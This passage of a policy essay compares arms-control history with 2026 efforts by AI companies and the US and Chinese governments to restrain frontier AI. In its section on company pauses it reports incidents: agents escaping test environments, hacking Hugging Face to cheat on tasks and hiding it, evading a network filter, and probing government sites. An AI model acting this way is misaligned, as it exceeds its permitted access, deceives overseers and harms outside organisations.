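| Chips spread to more countries and smaller sites | Registers and inspectors miss more of them | Rivals have more sites to watch or sabotage |
| Developers learn to train one model across many small sites | Each site can stay below the limit | Destroying one site no longer stops the project |
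| AI systems take over AI research | Tracking human researchers reveals less | Rivals have less time to respond |
| A dangerous model becomes public | No authority can recall it | No saboteur can destroy every copy |
| Major states refuse inspections | Verification fails | Deterrence can still use spies, but matching is riskier |
| Voters and companies come to depend on rapid progress | Governments find a treaty harder to accept | Concessions become costlier, but threats against a rival do not |

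Rivalry could therefore replace a treaty that failed for political reasons more easily than one that failed because chips and dangerous models had spread too far.

Barnett's evidence that the window is closing includes chip smuggling, the growing number of chips in smaller countries, published research on training across distant sites, and the race to automate AI research. But most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. He concedes that there is no clear point of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. Because of this uncertainty, nobody can say whether they have one year or ten.

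He recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them access over the internet instead. This would make the hardware easier to track, but also easier for a saboteur to find. It would also let a few owners cut everyone else off, which supporters of dispersed power want to avoid. He also proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their large data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. This would require less of either side. It would provide a baseline for a future treaty and, until then, give each government some of the warning it now has to get from spies.

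## What arms races and weapons bans of the past show

Rivals have held back from weapons before, both with and without treaties. In four of the cases below, governments relied mainly on watching each other, and in the other four they signed a treaty or tried to.

| Case | Written agreement | Could rivals see compliance? | Did rivals match it? | How long it lasted, and why it held or ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
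| Poison gas on the main battlefields of the Second World War | Geneva Protocol of 1925, without the United States or Japan | Use yes, stocks poorly | In use, but not in production | The whole war, for disputed reasons |
| Nuclear test moratorium | None, only public statements | Yes in the air, poorly underground | Yes | 1958 to 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed during the Berlin crisis |
| Presidential nuclear initiatives | None, only public statements | Poorly | Yes, within eight days | Since 1991, with compliance uncertain |
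| Pledges against destructive anti-satellite tests | National pledges and a non-binding UN resolution | Yes | Not by China, India or Russia | Since 2022, at little cost to those who pledged |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | Mostly | Yes for battleships | 1922 to 1936, when Japan left |
| Baruch Plan | Proposed in 1946 | It never came to that | No | Never began |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes, but France and China stayed out | Since 1963, because it covers only tests that others can detect |
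| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Hardly | No, the Soviet Union secretly broke it | In force since 1975, without inspectors |

### Poison gas in the Second World War

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, and many governments expected gas attacks in the Second. The Geneva Protocol banned its use, but many parties reserved the right to retaliate with gas. Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all built up large stocks, yet none of them used gas against the others on a large scale.

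Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. In 1942 Churchill publicly promised to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt made a similar threat a year later. Italy and Japan did use gas, in Ethiopia and China, against enemies who could not respond with it. This contrast is good evidence that deterrence worked, but it seems to have worked partly because of a mistake. Only Germany had nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but Hitler's advisers told him that the Allies probably had them too.

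In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro gives more weight to how armies preferred to fight. German commanders relied on rapid movement, so they had little use for a weapon that contaminated the ground ahead of them. Others stress the moral taboo. These explanations are hard to separate, because an army that dislikes a weapon also prepares badly for it, and so has more to fear from using it first.

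The restraint covered only the use of gas. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs so that the Americans could retaliate if attacked with gas, and the gas killed dozens of people.

### The test moratorium and the treaty after it

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Fallout alarmed people around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests. In August Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the others stopped theirs. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests before talks on a permanent ban opened in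 Geneva on 31 October.

The Soviet Union then tested twice more in early November. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its promise, but he kept to the moratorium. Tacit bargaining needs this kind of forgiveness. None of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. Explanations differ on how much the crisis mattered. Burr and Montford describe military pressure on both Khrushchev and Kennedy to resume testing. Moscow also complained about France, which had not promised to stop testing and had exploded its first bomb in 1960. Kennedy responded with underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. By then the Soviet Union had held 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear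 Test Ban Treaty*.

The moratorium may not have reduced testing over the longer run. At the earlier pace of about 39 atmospheric tests a year, the three countries would have carried out about 154 from 1959 to 1962. The two superpowers alone tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, although that figure includes underground tests. A pause in AI training could likewise end in a burst of training if developers kept preparing during it.

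The moratorium gave negotiators time to work on a treaty. Their main difficulty was telling small underground explosions from earthquakes. Scientists from both sides concluded in 1958 that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. New American data then suggested, wrongly, that this estimate was much too optimistic. Washington at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later thought eight to ten would be enough. Kennedy was willing to accept five or six, but Khrushchev would allow no more than three.

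The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors, which implies about 100 a year. Suppose five of those were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. Their chance of catching at least one test would be 68% with 20 inspections, 35% with eight and 14% with three. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, thought an imperfect system would discourage cheating well enough, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a watertight one.

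Khrushchev had another reason to refuse inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A country that is behind in AI may also reject inspections, even if it doesn't plan to cheat, because they would expose how far behind it is.

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up trying to ban underground nuclear tests. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which each could detect with its own instruments. Another 113 countries signed later, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but underground testing became routine and both went on developing new weapons.

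Kennedy also hoped to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. He told his envoy to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Under MIRI's draft treaty, Washington and Beijing would be expected to act together against countries that refuse to sign. The test ban negotiations suggest that two rivals may not agree to act against a third country even when they can agree on limits for themselves.

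### Matched cuts in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Gorbachev responded on 5 October with similar cuts, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. The two countries did this without a treaty or inspections. The nuclear security organisation NTI estimates that they withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals so far.

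No other case supports matched concessions as strongly, but the circumstances were unusual. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and Washington feared that Moscow might lose control of its weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so nuclear artillery in Europe had lost most of its purpose. Each side may have been giving up weapons it no longer wanted. They had also signed the START treaty in July, after years of talks in which they had learned a good deal about each other's forces.

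The cuts did not lead to a treaty on tactical weapons. NTI notes that because nobody verified the cuts, it is hard to establish whether both countries complied and whether they still intend to.

### Pledges not to blow up satellites

In November 2021 Russia destroyed a satellite with a missile, creating more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris. The following April, the United States became the first country to promise not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022), the State Department called the promise "verifiable and attributable by many parties". This description is fair because debris in orbit is hard to hide.

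In December 2022 the UN General Assembly supported the ban on destructive anti-satellite missile tests by 155 votes to nine, with nine abstentions. Far fewer governments have pledged not to conduct the tests themselves. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, counted 37, and Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* counted 38 by January 2025. Only four countries have destroyed a satellite in this way, and of these the United States has made the pledge but China, India and Russia have not. Governments that voted against the resolution told Sooi or the UN that they wanted a legally binding treaty first, found the ban too narrow, or distrusted American motives.

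The United States gave up little by promising not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the country depends on satellites more than others do, and had not said since the Cold War that it meant to field a dedicated weapon of this type. The promise still allows it to develop one, and even use it in a war. Secure World Foundation considers such missiles of little military use because everyone would know who had fired them and the debris would threaten the attacker's own satellites.

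The competition has continued in forms that leave less debris. The US Air Force secretary confirmed in 2026 that the United States had put weapons in orbit, but did not describe them. The Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) quotes an expert who says satellites are fairly easy to locate, but their capabilities and purposes are much harder to establish. China has a satellite that can grab another and tow it away, which could be used to clear junk or disable an enemy's spacecraft.

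A US military official has also confirmed that China tested a weapon in low-Earth orbit. According to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*, the weapon was designed to strike a target physically, but sources said the test left no dangerous debris. China may therefore have avoided the harm the pledges address without signing one, while continuing to develop the weapon. The 1963 test ban similarly reduced a danger to everyone, including the country doing the testing, but left the rivalry in place.

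### Counting battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 limited the total size of each country's battleship fleet. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries scrapped many ships and, with a few exceptions, agreed not to build new battleships for ten years.

The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. All five countries also wanted to save money after the war. Japan had demanded 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams and knew it would settle for 60%.

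The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each but did not limit how many each country could build, so navies competed in cruisers until a second treaty covered them in 1930. Some countries also built ships larger than permitted and reported false figures. A cap on large AI training runs could similarly lead developers to compete in smaller runs, or in getting more from models they already have.

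Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and left at the end of 1936. Some historians think the treaty had been a success until political change in Japan destroyed it, while others think it mainly recorded what the countries could afford in the 1920s. Many Japanese naval officers had resented from the start the ratio that gave Japan a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States, and their faction gained power after 1930.

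After Japan left the naval treaties, it built the Yamato, the largest battleship in the world. The Americans knew that Japan was building new battleships but badly underestimated the size of this ship and its guns. Battleships were easier to count than to assess, and the same is true of data centres today.

### The plan that would have frozen a lead

In 1946 the United States alone had the atomic bomb. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN under which an international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The authority could punish violators, and no country could use its Security Council veto to stop it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, refused to give up its veto, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

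*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz, gives two explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing superpower tension, secrecy, American domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. Boudreaux puts more weight on the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. He contrasts the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers agreed to only after each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

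If Boudreaux is right, an AI treaty that freezes every country at its current position may look to Beijing like another Baruch Plan, because the United States has much more computing power. MIRI's draft treaty avoids part of this problem because it would also stop the leader and give China an equal vote on the council. But China would still have to accept a permanent hardware gap or persuade the United States to reduce its own stock.

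Zaidi and Dafoe also find it encouraging that, between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led governments to seriously discuss ideas that would normally have seemed naive. A similar shock might briefly make an ambitious AI treaty possible, but the shock of 1945 was not enough to produce a comparable treaty on nuclear weapons.

### A ban without inspectors

The history of biological weapons shows that one country's restraint can help prepare the way for a treaty, and that a treaty can fail without verification. In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons and the United States began to destroy its stocks, which made an international ban easier to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), it was the first multilateral treaty to ban an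 entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it has 187 parties. The convention has no formal system for verifying compliance.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

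Historians still argue about why Moscow did this. Some former participants said their superiors assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Other accounts emphasise ambitious scientists who used military money to catch up in molecular biology, or the advantage of having a weapon that rivals had given up. If Moscow ran the programme because it thought the Americans were cheating, inspections on both sides might have prevented it. But if Moscow wanted an advantage over its rivals, it would probably have refused to sign a treaty with inspections.

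A group of experts began to study possible verification measures in 1991. Ten years later the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put the secrets of its biotechnology companies at risk. AI companies could make the same two arguments against inspections of their own work.

Nuclear treaties with stronger inspections have done better. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) looked at the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of agreement and found no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had failed significantly. Baker, who did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic about verifying limits on AI that needs a great deal of computing power. But three systems are a small sample. Even if each had a 50% chance of a major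 failure, there would be a one in eight chance that none failed. Some failures may also have gone unnoticed, as the Soviet biological weapons programme largely did for over 15 years.

### What carries over to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics often say the two technologies are too different to compare. She replies that most of these works do not require a close match, because they borrow concepts such as deterrence, identify mistakes to avoid, or use the 1940s to make bold proposals thinkable. This is a good defence of studying the history, but it doesn't support the claim that an AI treaty would work because a nuclear one did, since that claim depends on the cases being alike.

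Commercial value makes restraint harder in AI. Governments saved money by building fewer battleships, but a company that shelves a model loses revenue, and its customers lose a useful product. Businesses can favour restraint when they would suffer the harm themselves. By January 2025, 54 companies from 17 countries had signed a statement supporting the ban on destructive satellite tests, because debris threatens their spacecraft. AI companies also share an interest in preventing a disaster that would turn the public against all of them, but each gains by being ahead.

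Private companies also lead the development of AI, while governments ordered the weapons in all eight cases and could cancel the orders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take the point about private companies from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, along with two other points: AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories, and it changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The point about small laboratories applies better to new algorithms than to frontier training, which still needs large, visible data centres.

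Slow negotiations are a more serious problem for AI than they were for nuclear testing. Almost five years passed between the opening of the Geneva talks and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but an atmospheric explosion was as easy to detect at the end as at the beginning. A limit on the size of AI training runs would become far too loose over five years of talks, because training methods keep improving.

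Methods of verifying arms treaties may only partly work for AI. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no comparable way to tell a dangerous AI system from a safe one before it does harm. Methods for studying the inside of a model are not yet good enough to convince all experts, let alone rival governments.

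Secrecy also offers little protection. In Hatz's review, Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that even wartime security would not keep the key ideas of advanced AI from leaking. Competitors would stay close behind, so a leader that planned to leave its safety work until the last moment would have little time for it.

The least familiar difference is that AI might not obey its owner. Restraint was easier where a weapon also endangered its user. Gas could blow back over the troops who released it, fallout reached the countries that tested nuclear weapons, and debris from destroyed satellites threatens the attacker's own satellites. A real risk of losing control of AI could therefore help rivals to hold back. But governments could measure fallout and count debris, whereas they still disagree about how likely AI is to escape control. Several works that Hatz reviewed note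 that no event like Hiroshima has created a common view of the danger from AI.

### How much eight cases can prove

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous. Writers who look for precedents remember the weapons that rivals limited and tend to forget those that nobody tried to limit. They may also miss restraint that left no trace because it never broke down. Two of the eight cases involve the same negotiations, and four took place during the Cold War or as it was ending. Hatz notes that some of the historians she reviewed make a similar point about the early nuclear period, which happened only once and so cannot show what different choices would have led to.

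The effect of verification is also hard to separate from the effect of the weapon itself. Governments accepted limits on battleships and atmospheric tests partly because both were easy to see. Adding inspectors to a treaty on something easier to hide might not produce the same result. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also points out that states mostly enforce arms control by reciprocity, so even a well-verified treaty depends on how the other parties would respond to a breach.

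The cases show that enemies can hold back without trusting each other, and that signing an agreement does not by itself guarantee compliance. They can't show how often restraint succeeds, and a different selection of cases could make restraint look much less reliable. In the first months of the Second World War, for instance, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft dropped bombs on London, apparently by mistake. British bombers attacked Berlin the next night, and within weeks both air forces were bombing cities deliberately.

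## How AI companies and governments have behaved under competition

Most restraint in frontier AI so far has come from companies, and most of it dates from 2026. If rivalry restrains developers, other companies should hold back when one does. Agreements that work should lead signatories to build or release less than they otherwise would. But companies can also stop because of an accident, a law or public anger, and if several stop at once for such a reason, they can appear to be matching each other.

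### Promises with a way out

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that by then the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic had given up a head start for about a year. Nobody matched its restraint, and hardly anyone could have, because few people outside the company knew what it was holding back.

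In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies publicly promised to define the risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu. This is still one of the most widely shared promises among AI companies, but each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

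Some companies also wrote exceptions for competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, under which Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to regulate.

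As in tit for tat, these clauses let a company lower its standards when a rival has lower ones, but they don't require it to raise them when a rival has higher ones. If every developer had such a clause, one careless company could lead all the others to loosen their safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Rivalry best explains this reversal, since the new condition depends on how close the competitors are. The condition also fits the argument that only a leader can slow down without being overtaken. But several companies are close at the frontier, so the condition may seldom be met. If all of them adopted it, nobody would pause in a close race, which is when *Racing to the Precipice* finds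 that developers have most reason to skimp on safety.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that the agents did this to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing. Martin considers the attack one of the causes of that autumn's alarm.

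OpenAI announced in August that for two weeks it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

A second pause followed within weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got round a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then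 reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These pauses are the closest of all the episodes to restraint on pace. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch while its competitors were still releasing models. Incidents explain the pauses much better than rivalry does, because no competitor had offered to stop in return and no government had threatened to attack OpenAI's data centres.

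Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations that summer and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But its Claude models had escaped from test environments and broken into the systems of outside organisations, so the two companies may have paused for the same reason and not in response to each other. The evidence of matching would be stronger if a company with no such incident had stopped training because OpenAI had. Google, Meta and xAI announced no comparable halt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though with restricted access at first.

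A rival would also have found the pauses hard to match. OpenAI did not invite others to join or say what it would do if they declined, and outsiders had to take its word for what it had stopped. Pausing to repair safeguards did not commit OpenAI to any restraint afterward, so a rival that joined could not have known what it would get in return.

### Calls to slow down together

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on AI companies to improve the best models more slowly. Within 24 hours, Martin writes, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Martin thinks the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. If each would slow down given that assurance, their situation is closer to a trust dilemma.

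Pressure from investors may still put the two companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety concerns would delay his company's share sale. The delay would be some sacrifice for OpenAI, but it limits fundraising rather than AI development.

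It is easy for AI company leaders to endorse restraint in public without practicing it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay, but he had also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training and then announced the founding of xAI less than four months later.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed more openly. On 15 September, according to ETV Bharat, he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that a company can hold back one product by itself, but it doesn't show that a company would do so if the delay meant losing the lead.

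Views within Meta vary more than Zuckerberg's remarks suggest. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, is now Meta's chief AI officer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he published an essay on 22 November saying he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. He urged AI researchers to leave the "default path". He has not announced that Meta will train more slowly.

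### Letting outsiders in

Amodei also promised in his essay that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, a step the company could take on its own. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, then began admitting a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR may publish its findings on risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may redact limited categories only, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

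Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reason for this arrangement. The company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but evaluators can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem on a larger scale.

The arrangement with Accenture is weaker. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard METR meets much better than Accenture.

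On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI signed voluntarily. But he argues that the assessors' access falls short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a later White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz fears the company is retreating from the pledge, though he hopes the programme will lead to fuller access.

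This is the clearest case of one company matching another's concession, though OpenAI gave less in return, like the cautious state in Downs and Rocke's simulation. Competition for a good reputation probably contributed, as the theory of a race to the top predicts, but so did the incidents and the public attention that followed. Both companies were under pressure to show that someone independent was monitoring them.

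Neither company slowed down. METR now works with both, so it might help with a later agreement by confirming to each company that the other was keeping to a limit, without revealing the other's secrets. Both companies would have to accept a limit, and OpenAI would have to give METR enough access. No Chinese developer is part of the arrangement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. His administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems that far exceed humans. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee to oversee them, and an external auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

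The accord committed Meta as well as the companies that had called for a slowdown, which Amodei's essay alone could not do. Including more companies may have weakened its terms. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord held OpenAI to an easier standard than the one Altman had accepted two weeks earlier.

Political and public pressure best explains the accord. All six companies signed on the same day, after a summer of incidents, with the president as host. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the AI companies. Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders may examine and publish. They did not promise to train smaller models, delay releases or stop at any level of capability.

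American law did not require any of the year's pauses either. California's main law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not limit what they may build. In Congress, Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development, and Democratic senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 on human responsibility in military AI. Neither bill had passed by late November.

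### Washington's argument about China

American leaders usually cite China to justify opposing stricter rules. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins".

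International rules have met the same resistance. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration and the United States refused. In November 2026, VOA reports, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. But he had also begun to accept some limits. After meeting Xi Jinping that month, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

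In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri argues that talk of a race weakens safety rules at home and abroad, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Each government removes safeguards because it fears that a less cautious rival will overtake it. The rival does the same, and both become less safe. Abiri thinks the idea survives because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer a simple story.

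Abiri then disputes three benefits that supporters of deregulation promise: a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security. The gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which suggests that a lead would not last. Clear rules can support innovation by reducing uncertainty for investors, and environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. Weak rules would harm security, first by helping adversaries to spread disinformation, then by making biological weapons easier to build, and finally by letting developers deploy systems that nobody can control.

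His argument about the lead is weaker than the percentages suggest. These percentages usually compare scores on a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) explains that the later gap of 2.7% is a difference of 39 points, which means that users would prefer the top American model about 55% of the time. This shows that the two models are close in everyday use, but not how they compare on the hardest tasks. A country can also stay ahead for years if it keeps making new advances, even if rivals copy each one within months. His argument about security is stronger, because a dangerous model that escapes or leaks causes harm whoever is leading.

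Some evidence supports Abiri's view of the effect on rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, partly in the name of American leadership. The European Commission gave up its proposed AI liability law in February 2025, the same week Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation. The EU later postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

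But competition is only part of the explanation. The European Commission saw little chance of agreement on the liability law, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Some governments have also made their rules stricter. California passed its law despite the competition, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Fear of falling behind seems to be a bigger obstacle to limits on frontier development than to rules on transparency or content.

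### Beijing's answer

China's government rejects the call to slow down but asks for more international coordination. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to the American debate in September by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and saying that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI development, Qi reports. Two weeks later, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), he said China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and was ready to keep talking to Washington.

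These positions are compatible, because coordination doesn't have to include limits on training. Chinese officials mostly describe coordination as a way to share AI's benefits and manage its risks. A country that is behind has good reason to want wider access to the technology but little reason to want a freeze.

The Chinese experts quoted in Qi's article, which appeared in the state-run Global Times, go further and see the American debate as an attempt to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says companies call for a slowdown because Chinese models are catching up, and that they all want others to slow down while they keep going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

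The newspaper chose experts who agree with its line, but part of their case is sound. In his essay, Amodei called for a slower pace, but also for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese companies. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan would slow China more than the United States. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan.

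The rest of the case made by Qi's experts is harder to defend. OpenAI did slow down, at least briefly, and at its own expense. The experts treat both the companies' calls to slow down and Washington's refusal to do so as containment. If both count as evidence of hostility, it is hard to see what American conduct could count against it. This kind of bias can make tacit bargaining almost impossible. A pause that Chinese observers could verify, with no new export controls attached, would test the experts' view better than anything Washington has tried.

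### A channel for incidents

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The two governments published similarly worded accounts of the outcome, but neither defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

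The channel could matter a great deal in a crisis, because a quick explanation could prevent retaliation for something nobody had ordered. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would persuade the other that runaway agents inside its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. Such an incident was no longer a remote possibility after the Hugging Face hack.

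Huxiu connects the channel to a different incident. In the spring, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the report. CNN published the story on 18 September, citing four sources, and negotiators from both countries met in New York two days later. But the Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has connected the two events. Two days is also little time to develop a diplomatic proposal, so at most the story may have made an existing idea seem more urgent.

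The US and Chinese governments kept their talks separate from their competition. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip export controls were not on the agenda. Earlier in September, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, and Beijing objected but still took part in the talks. This separation made agreement easier but left the pace of AI development out of the talks.

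### The Shenzhen meeting

The two presidents met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi said that the countries should work together against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a more specific understanding that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

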